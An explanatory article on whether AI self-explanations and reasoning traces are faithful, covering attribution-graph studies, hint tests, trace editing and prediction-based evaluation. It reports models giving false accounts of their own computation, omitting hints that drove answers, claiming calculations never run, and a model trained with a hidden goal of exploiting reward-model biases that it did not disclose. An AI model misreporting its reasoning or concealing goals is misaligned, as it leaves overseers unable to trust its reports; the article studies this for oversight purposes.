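# Persuasive but unfaithful explanations when AI systems explain AI systems

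## What is an AI system doing when it explains itself or another AI system?

An explanation of an AI system describes in words why the system gave an output, what it did on a task, or how some part of it works. Increasingly, AI systems write these explanations. For example, a chatbot describes how it reached an answer, a coding program lists the tests it ran, or one model writes a label for a component inside another. These explanations tend to be fluent and sensible, but they may not be faithful. A faithful explanation correctly describes what caused the output or what the system did, and readers often can't tell from the text alone whether an explanation is faithful.

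### Language models, activations and agents

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on language models. Developers train these models on large amounts of text rather than writing rules for them to follow, and during training the models learn their own strategies for solving problems. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), these strategies are contained in the billions of computations behind every word, and developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

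The network passes the input text through a stack of layers to produce an output. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of text. Researchers search activations for directions that each seem to represent a single concept, such as Texas or "a number ending in 5", and call these directions features. A circuit is a set of network parts that together carry out a task. To find out whether a feature matters, researchers intervene by changing it and checking whether the output changes.

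*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When prompted to complete a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". Its features for Texas were active as it did so, although the word "Texas" was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had gone through an intermediate step without writing it down.

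*Opening the Black Box*, a survey of this research by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes implicit reasoning, which a model does internally, from explicit reasoning, in which it writes out steps as text before it answers. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model might write that it needs the third side, use Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, and add the three sides to get 30 cm.

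Written steps like these can help a model reach its answer. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take silently, and the text it has already produced serves as a kind of external memory. But the network still computes every token of the trace silently, through its activations, and Pan and colleagues review a good deal of evidence that models take shortcuts in this silent computation, for instance by jumping straight from the subject of a question to a familiar answer.

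An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a command line, using the results to choose its next action. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how coding with AI changed inside one company. Until about 2025, staff copied snippets of code out of a chatbot. Then agents began to edit whole files, and they now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

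### Four kinds of explanation

The reasoning trace comes before the answer. Users read it to decide whether to trust the answer, developers read it to find out why a model went wrong, and safety staff check it for signs of deception. To try to measure how much researchers rely on it, Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers whose abstracts mention chain of thought and had a language model, GPT-4o, sort them by their claims. In 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim held only if the trace reflected the model's actual computation. About 30 of the 217 relied on the trace for safety purposes such as human oversight. The figures are approximate because a model did the sorting, but this reliance on the trace is clearly common.

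An after-the-fact explanation justifies or describes an answer the system has already produced. Its reader is usually the person who asked, who must decide whether to act on the answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and had it name one more symptom to ask about. It proposed visual disturbances, then explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. A clinician might well order tests because of that explanation. In this case the explanation was right, at least in outline. Features for preeclampsia were active inside the model, and when the researchers suppressed them, the top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a symptom that fits a rival diagnosis.

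A work report is an agent's statement of what it did, checked and achieved on a task. Engineers read it before merging the agent's code into a product, and researchers read it before believing an experimental result and choosing what to run next. Much of what a work report describes happened outside the neural network and is recorded in files and command logs, so anyone with the time can check the report against those records, and researchers can count false reports.

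The remaining kind of explanation describes another model's internals. For example, an AI system may write a short label for a feature after examining the passages of text that activate it, or describe what a circuit does. The readers are safety researchers and auditors who must judge whether a model has acquired an unwanted goal and whether it is fit for use. Anthropic describes an experiment on a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit the biases of the auxiliary models that score answers during training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but the goal was visible in its features. In 2025, a person needed a few hours to understand by hand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words, while reasoning traces run to thousands of words. Anthropic suggested that AI might have to help.

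### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

A simple addition problem shows how much a model's explanation of its answer can differ from how it produced that answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. They built a more readable stand-in for the model from 30 million features and used it to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features fed into which to produce the output.

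For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel pathways. One estimated the sum. Features for adding something near 57 fed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed another for a sum near 92. The other pathway computed only the last digit. A feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 fed a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model looks this up in a memorised addition table for single digits. Neither pathway gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

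The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got there, it described the method children learn at school, in which six and nine make fifteen, you carry the one, and three plus five plus one makes nine. The researchers also traced how the model produced the 95 in this longer conversation and found the same rough-size and last-digit features as before.

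The reply is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 with the 9. Barez and colleagues classify the case as an omission and call such accounts lossy rather than false. That seems too generous, because the reply states that the model carried a one and added the tens, while the graph shows it making a rough estimate instead.

An attribution graph describes a stand-in for the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test on the original. Their test for addition was unusually clear. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also became active on text with no obvious connection to sums, including a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Counting 36 volumes on from 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, as expected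 if the feature supplies the last digit. However, they got satisfying graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even a good graph captures only a fraction of the model's computation. The addition example proves that a model can give a correct answer with a false account of how it got there, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

The order also matters, because the model gave its explanation after the answer. If it had written out the carrying first, it could have used those steps to produce the 95, and the same sentences might have been accurate.

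### Confabulation and lying

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. Claude could give a wrong explanation of how it added 36 and 59 without any such belief or aim. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which people wrote for other people, but learned to do arithmetic separately, as training shaped its circuits directly. Its explanation therefore need not match its method, and Anthropic says Claude "seems to be unaware" of that method.

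The better word is confabulation, which means giving a false account, and need not involve any intent to deceive. Neurologists use it for patients who fill gaps in memory with invented events and believe they are real. The comparison with AI systems is useful if it is limited to their output, leaving open whether they have any experience.

Other false accounts seem less innocent. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but researchers found no sign of one inside the model. Anthropic calls this bullshitting, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for producing an answer without caring whether it is true. The model with the hidden goal comes closer to lying, because the relevant information was present inside it but did not appear in its replies.

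A reader cannot tell from one false explanation which of these cases it is. Distinguishing them takes evidence from the model's activations or from its behaviour across many situations. The difference hardly matters to someone about to act on the explanation, which is equally wrong either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to fix the model. Training against deception may do little for a system that has no access to the facts it is supposed to report.

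### Why AI systems now explain AI systems

The main reason is volume. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the company warns that lines of code measure quantity and that the real productivity gain is almost certainly smaller. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers still approve the code.

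Research is going the same way, though less evenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's figure that agents complete only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. At Anthropic, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, compared with 23% for two human researchers in about a week, though the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The agents worked for 800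 hours in total, so a person following along at their pace for eight hours a day would need twenty working weeks.

Individual users can also start more hours of agent work in a day than they could watch. OpenAI found that by June 2026, the heaviest 1% of its coding agent's daily users within the company regularly started more than 60 hours of work in a day, spread across agents running in parallel.

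Anthropic calls human code review a new bottleneck, and the problem extends well beyond AI companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. When firms used agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision.

AI systems also do some of the reviewing. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to the codebase before they are merged. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude.

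The person responsible for a piece of work may know it mainly through an AI system's account of it. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Reading the account carefully mostly tests whether it is convincing, and a convincing account isn't necessarily faithful or useful for predicting what the system will do next. Someone who checks Claude's reply about 36 + 59 line by line, for example, will find correct arithmetic at every step but come away with the wrong idea of how the model added the numbers.

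## Should an explanation be convincing, faithful or predictive?

Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was convincing but not faithful. Faithfulness is one of three standards researchers use to judge explanations, and they often disagree about which one matters. A plausible explanation convinces a human reader, whether or not it is true of the system. A predictively useful explanation helps a reader predict the system's behaviour on new inputs. An explanation can meet any one of these standards and fail the other two.

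### Plausibility and faithfulness

Much later work takes its definitions from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, in which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated plausibility from faithfulness and criticized other researchers for confusing the two. They describe a system with an extra component that is trained on human-written justifications and writes one for each decision. The component learns to write what a person would write, but nothing in its training makes the text reflect how the model decides. They worry about a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since an implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious.

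People's opinions of an explanation can't show whether it is faithful, because if they already knew how the model worked, they wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against using correct answers to test faithfulness, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has to describe whatever went wrong.

They also reject the idea that an explanation must be faithful if it helps people do their jobs. They imagine a heat map, a display that highlights the words supposedly behind a model's decision. This one highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong, so it doesn't reflect how the model decided. Users trust the sensible-looking maps more, so they follow the model more often when it is right and make better decisions.

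Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the input or the model and checking the effect. Deleting the words that a heat map marks as important should change the model's decision, and deleting the unimportant words should not. The test must be one that the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper about tools that translate activations into English, states this requirement explicitly and cites an earlier finding that some explanation methods produce the same output even after researchers scramble the model's learned parameters. The output of those methods therefore doesn't describe what the model learned.

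Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is much shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong on some inputs. Researchers had been using single counterexamples to prove methods unfaithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg call unproductive because every method would fail. They suggest asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for explaining a model that judges the sentiment of film reviews, but not one that answers questions. They left the field to develop a way to measure this. Any such measure would average over many inputs, which can hide failures on the few that matter most.

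### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Barez and colleagues split faithfulness into conditions that researchers can check separately. The conditions were written for reasoning traces, but they make sense for other explanations too. The perimeter problem, in which a triangle has legs of 5 and 12 cm and a hypotenuse of 13 cm, illustrates each one.

- Causal relevance: every stated step has to matter. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
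- Causal dependence: the answer has to come from the stated reasoning and not from something else. Suppose the prompt contains a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. The model might write out Pythagoras' theorem as before, copy the 32 and never mention the hint.
- Completeness: the explanation has to disclose all the critical causes. It doesn't have to list every computation in the network.
- Soundness: the reasoning has to meet the proper standards for its subject, such as logic or the law.

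Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because the model can itself reason incorrectly. If a model forgets the hypotenuse and adds only 5 and 12, a faithful explanation will contain that mistake. Correcting it would make the explanation more plausible but less faithful. They still include soundness because people often want a model whose decision process they can follow and learn from. But they also call the conditions jointly necessary, which is hard to reconcile with soundness not being strictly required. It is simpler to define faithfulness by relevance, dependence and completeness, and to treat soundness as something we want from the model's reasoning.

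The conditions are useful because explanations fail in different ways, which take different checks to detect. A model may write that the hypotenuse is 16 and then use 13 in the next step. That breaks relevance, completeness and soundness, but a careful reader can spot it in the text. An explanation that omits the influence of a hint breaks dependence and completeness, and usually relevance, but each step may look fine. Detecting the omission requires running the model again without the hint. When a model reaches an answer by a shortcut that it doesn't mention, its explanation may break only completeness, and detecting that can require looking at the model's activations.

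### Testing an explanation by prediction

Tests based on prediction don't require knowing what happened inside the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed giving people an input and an explanation and asking them to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. They also proposed asking people what would have to change in an input to get a different output. The version that became popular changes the input and asks people to predict the new output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, said they knew of no earlier measurement of this kind on a machine-learning model. Researchers call the altered input a counterfactual and the property they are testing counterfactual simulatability.

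Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the test to explanations in ordinary language. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In a real case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 said it wasn't. The explanation was coherent and accurate, but it would mislead a reader about what the model would do.

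The researchers scored explanations on precision and generality. Precision is the share of altered questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer, counting only questions that the explanation bears on. Generality is how varied those questions are, so "people do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork". Precision was only about 80% on questions with two possible answers, and it did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanation. To check the method, the researchers made the model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

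A figure like 80% is hard to interpret alone, because a reader might have done as well with no explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have the reader predict twice. The reader first sees the original question, the model's answer and the altered question. Then the reader sees the same things plus the explanation. The gain in accuracy is the score. Since a reader who starts at 90% has little room to improve, they also divide by the room available:

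normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Raising prediction accuracy from 60% to 70% is a normalised gain of 25%, and raising it from 90% to 95% is a gain of 50%. A gain of 100% means perfect prediction, 0% means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled the reader. Claude's story about carrying the one would produce a gain of about zero on simple sums, because anyone who can add already knows what the model will answer.

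Essays and summaries are harder to score than yes-or-no answers. Limpijankit and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, let the reader predict a set of possible outputs and count the prediction as right if the real output is in that set.

### A false explanation that predicts 90 of 100 decisions

Here is an invented example. A model screens pull requests, which are code changes that programmers submit for review, and flags some for a closer look. It flags every request of over 400 lines and no others. But when asked, it explains that it flags requests touching authentication code, the code that checks who a user is. A team submits 100 requests:

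| | Over 400 lines (flagged) | 400 lines or fewer (not flagged) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches authentication code | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Does not touch it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

A reader who believes the explanation expects the model to flag the 40 authentication requests and leave the other 60 alone. The reader is right about 36 of the authentication requests and 54 of the others, which makes 90 correct predictions out of 100. Always guessing "not flagged" would get 58 right, so the gain is 32 points, or a normalised gain of 76%.

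Now suppose the programmers shorten the 36 long authentication requests to below 400 lines, still touching the same code. The model flags none of them. The reader, relying on the explanation, expects it to flag all 36 and is wrong every time. Across all 100 requests, the reader is now right 54 times, while someone who always guesses "not flagged" is right 94 times.

The explanation predicted well at first only because the long requests in that batch also tended to involve authentication. It is also more plausible than the truth, since a careful reviewer would worry about authentication code and a line count sounds crude. A team that believed it might stop checking small authentication changes by hand, and a three-line change can break a login system. Its plausibility didn't make it predictive, though. If the long requests had mostly arrived on Tuesdays, an implausible explanation such as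 "it flags requests that arrive on Tuesdays" would have predicted well too.

A faithful explanation can also be useless for prediction. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are perfectly faithful to it. But people can't easily interpret the weights, so they can't use them to predict what the model will do.

Altering inputs exposed the false explanation of the pull requests, but this doesn't always work. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver on the slide rule, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales. It reproduces the human skill of multiplication, but most people don't multiply that way. If two processes give the same output for every input, no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some tests of faithfulness rely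 on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. When that assumption fails, researchers have to look inside the model, as they did for 36 + 59.

### How much do self-explanations help?

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 models, including ones from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models made yes-or-no judgements about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon quit. Some questions were moral dilemmas. For most tasks, the altered input was another profile from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. The study used 7,000 pairs of original and altered inputs, and five other language models took the role of the reader.

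Every model's explanations helped, raising readers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. This is a normalised gain of 11% to 37%, so the best explanations fixed about a third of the readers' mistakes. The gain varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation left all five readers wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could do nothing and let four men die, or swerve and kill four women. It did nothing, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

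Mayne and colleagues treat normalised gain as a measure of faithfulness, and they ran a good control. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. They take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. That seems reasonable, but roughly nine tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a different model, which had no access to the computation it was supposedly explaining. That model may have described criteria that both models share, or given a sensible account of the task. The false explanation of the pull requests scored 76%, about twice as much as the best real model, so a high gain is weak evidence of faithfulness unless the altered inputs are well chosen.

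The results are worse for behaviour that surprises people. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used an AI agent to find unexpected behaviours, mostly in response to real users' prompts, and to look for their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts to state the range of numbers that a short function could return. The function's parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". With the names changed to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

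They then asked two Qwen models to explain their own odd behaviours and gave the explanations to five AI readers, who had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The explanations didn't help at all. Karvonen and colleagues suggest their results may differ from Mayne's because sorting tidy profiles is a very different task from making a strange mistake in a long conversation. If so, self-explanations help least when a model has done something odd, which is when people tend to want them most.

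All of these readers were AI systems. Hong and Roth (2026) also tested 28 people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asking them to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The participants became much more confident but barely more accurate, although Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would classify police work as dangerous. Hong and Roth acknowledge that better prediction doesn't prove an explanation is faithful.

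The study is small, but it gives reason to be cautious about AI readers. In the wider experiment, explanations raised a strong AI reader's accuracy by about 15 points and a weak one's by about 30. On the questions that people also answered, which had two possible answers each, the AI reader agreed with people only about 60% of the time.

AI readers can also score well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that sorts biographies by occupation. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier had got wrong, so a reader that always gave the true answer would score 50%. Readers that saw only the category names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 70% on several datasets. They were doing the task themselves and making many of the same mistakes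 as the classifier.

One fix is to hide the category names behind labels like "Class 1", but then a dummy explanation that only named the predicted category beat every real method, because it revealed what the labels meant. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the model's errors, comparing methods against this kind of dummy explanation, and using several AI readers. Hase and Potts (2026) train models on this kind of score in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Their remedy for general questions is to keep only altered inputs where the reader and the model disagree about the right answer, so the reader can't succeed by solving the problem alone.

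Good writing doesn't seem to be what makes an explanation predictive. In a later experiment, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had three small models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. A stock phrase naming the sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer made an AI reader 10 to 17 points more accurate at predicting the models' answers. When a language model turned the highest-ranked evidence into smoother prose, the gain was about 2 points. After-the-fact explanations added 3 to 4 points, and reasoning traces added 18 to 24. But much of what the traces supplied was information about the passage, since one model's trace raised accuracy by 24 points for its own answers and by 18 for the answers of other models. Hong and Roth's earlier study and the one by Chen and colleagues, however, found no clear advantage for traces over after-the-fact explanations.

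### Which standard should win?

Plausibility is the easiest criterion to argue against. Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, argue that nobody should use it to evaluate or optimise explanations. Yet in a review they cite, 68 of 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation used plausibility, more than used any of the other eleven criteria. Their main argument is that people and machines decide differently, so a machine's explanation shouldn't be judged by how well it matches a human's. Optimising for plausibility also produces convincing explanations of wrong decisions, which lead users to accept those decisions. Jin and colleagues allow plausibility only as a step towards something users need. For example, if developers could make explanations plausible only when the decision was right, users could rely on plausibility to identify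 right decisions.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, take the softer position that the right standard depends on how the explanation is used. They agree that demand for friendly, readable explanations may be making them less faithful, and that a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation may choose the wrong treatment. They contrast the doctor's case with settings where a user is trying to learn something. This distinction seems right, though mostly because the learner is asking about the subject, not the system. For example, Claude's description of carrying the one is a good answer for a child who wants to know how to add.

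For everyone else, the dispute is between faithfulness and prediction. Chen and colleagues prefer prediction, because people use explanations to form expectations of what a system will do, and a faithful account that nobody can use doesn't help with that. On this view, faithfulness matters only to the extent that it improves predictions. Predictions are also much easier to check, because researchers can observe whether a prediction came true but rarely know the true cause of an output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, wants to keep plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness as complementary standards, since no single measure is enough for every task.

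Prediction scores are limited because they come from cases someone can already check. As Karvonen and colleagues admit, anyone who can run the model on an altered prompt has no need to predict the result. Explanations are most valuable for questions that such a run can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Karvonen and colleagues still defend testing on checkable cases, because a method that fails there is unlikely to work on harder ones. This is a better argument for taking failures seriously than for trusting successes, since an explanation can predict a model's ordinary behaviour almost perfectly and leave out the one condition under which the model acts differently. Mayne and colleagues accept that their measure is an average, which may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also leave open whether their results hold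 for a model with a reason to hide its reasoning.

So oversight needs faithfulness, and prediction is useful mainly as a way of testing for it. The quality of the test depends on which inputs the tester picks. In the original batch of pull requests, length and authentication gave different predictions for only ten requests, the four short ones that touched authentication code and the six long ones that didn't. The explanation got all ten wrong, so a tester who had looked at those alone would have rejected it. But to pick those ten, the tester would first have had to think of length as a possible cause.

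## Do written reasoning traces show what drove the answer?

Researchers can test whether a reasoning trace shows what drove an answer by planting a possible cause themselves. They add something to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, check whether the answer changes, and read the trace for any mention of the addition. In other experiments, they leave the prompt alone and edit the trace. Traces often omit something that changed the answer, but the measured rate of omission depends heavily on the model, the planted cue, and the person or program doing the counting.

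### The hint test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out a typical version of the test:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with no hint.
2. The model answers the same question again, this time with a hint towards a wrong answer. For example, the prompt may add that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. The researcher keeps only the cases where the model switched to C. If it had chosen C anyway, or switched to D, the case doesn't count.
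4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the trace from the hinted run and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

Researchers usually call the share of switched answers whose traces acknowledge the hint the "faithfulness rate". The name overstates what the test measures, which is whether the trace discloses one cause that the researcher already knows about. A trace can mention the hint and still be wrong about everything else.

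The approach goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one set-up, every example in the prompt had its correct option in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, and Barez and colleagues report that the models never mentioned the pattern in their traces. When the bias pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for it. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 points on a suite of tasks.

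Those models wrote out their steps because they were prompted to, whereas later "reasoning models" learn in training to write long traces before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%, according to Barez and colleagues. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace was not evidence that the model had disclosed the hint.

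In one case, researchers also looked inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The trace worked through several steps to a cosine of 0.8, and from there to 4. Barez and colleagues recount that the model's internals showed it working backwards from the hinted 4, choosing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. A reader of the trace would see a calculation that happened to agree with the hint.

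### Editing the trace

The hint test looks for what is missing from a trace. It doesn't show whether the model used the steps it did write. To find that out, researchers change the trace and have the model answer from the changed version. The perimeter problem, with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, shows how the main edits work:

- Cutting: the researcher deletes everything after the line that gives the hypotenuse as 13. If the model still answers 30, it didn't need to write the remaining steps.
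- Corrupting: the researcher changes the hypotenuse to 16. A model that relies on this line should now answer 33. If it answers 30, it got the number some other way.
- Paraphrasing: the researcher rewrites the steps in different words with the same meaning. If the answer changes, the model was responding to something in the wording that a reader wouldn't recognise as part of the reasoning.
- Replacing: the researcher swaps the whole trace for three dots. If the answer survives, the trace contributed nothing to it.

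In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) made edits like these to the traces of Claude models. Young reports that how much the answer depended on the trace varied substantially from task to task. The same model's answers can depend on its written steps for one kind of problem but largely not for another.

An answer that doesn't change can also have more than one explanation. If a model still answers 30 after someone changes the 13 to 16, it may have ignored the trace, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it without saying so. Models do silently correct their own mistakes. Lanham's team and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) both report traces with a wrong intermediate step and a correct final answer.

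The Arcuschin study is useful because it looked for failures that occur without a planted hint, so they can't be blamed on an artificial prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, models solving problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for university students, occasionally inserted a nonsensical simplification or leap and still gave the correct solution. The written argument would not have led to that solution, so the model must have reached it at least partly by other means, such as remembering the answer.

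Barez and colleagues treat silent correction as less harmful than hiding a hint, since the answer is right. But the harm depends on what the reader needs the trace for. Silent correction doesn't hurt a user who only needs the perimeter, but it gives a mathematician who needs a valid proof an invalid one, and it misleads a developer looking for the source of the model's answers.

### Twelve open models in 2026

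Until recently, most of these results came from a few models. Young ran the hint test on 12 open-weight (downloadable) models from nine families. The 498 questions came from MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hints in the prompt made the models switch to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint.

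Overall, 69.7% of the traces did. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Bigger models did not reliably score higher. GPT-OSS-120B, which uses about 5 billion of its parameters at a time, scored 84.9%, while QwQ-32B, which uses all 32 billion, scored 56.3%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and Benton's team had measured. Young offers several possible reasons. Young's hints were more direct. For instance, the earlier study revealed the expected answer in a snippet of Python code, while Young's prompt stated in plain English which answer the automated grader would accept. The model behind the online service may also have changed, and the judge may have accepted looser acknowledgements of the hints. Whatever the reasons, neither figure can be quoted as the definitive faithfulness score for DeepSeek-R1.

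Young's own data show how much the judge matters. A second method began with a keyword search and accepted any trace that contained a matching phrase, such as "the professor believes". Only traces with no match went to a panel of three language models. This method put the overall rate at 82.6%, and the gap was much larger for some hints:

| Hint in the prompt | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
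|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Suppose a trace contains a statement that the professor favours C, a promise to work the problem out independently, and then an argument for C. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for an admission that the answer *depended* on the professor may not. The stricter standard seems better for someone deciding whether to trust the answer, because such a trace gives the impression that the professor made no difference.

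Young concludes that models are least likely to acknowledge social pressure (the professor and the earlier conversation) and most likely to acknowledge rule-breaking. Claude's judgements support this, but under the other method the professor is the most acknowledged hint. Young also says the ranking of models is stable across the two methods. This is roughly true of the top and bottom, but Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh under Claude's judgements to first under the other method, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth. A developer choosing a model for its readable traces would want to decide what counts as an acknowledgement before looking at the scores.

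Most users read the final answer and not the trace. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, which may be too strong, since a short reply to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of what came before it. But a user who sees only such a reply cannot learn about the hint.

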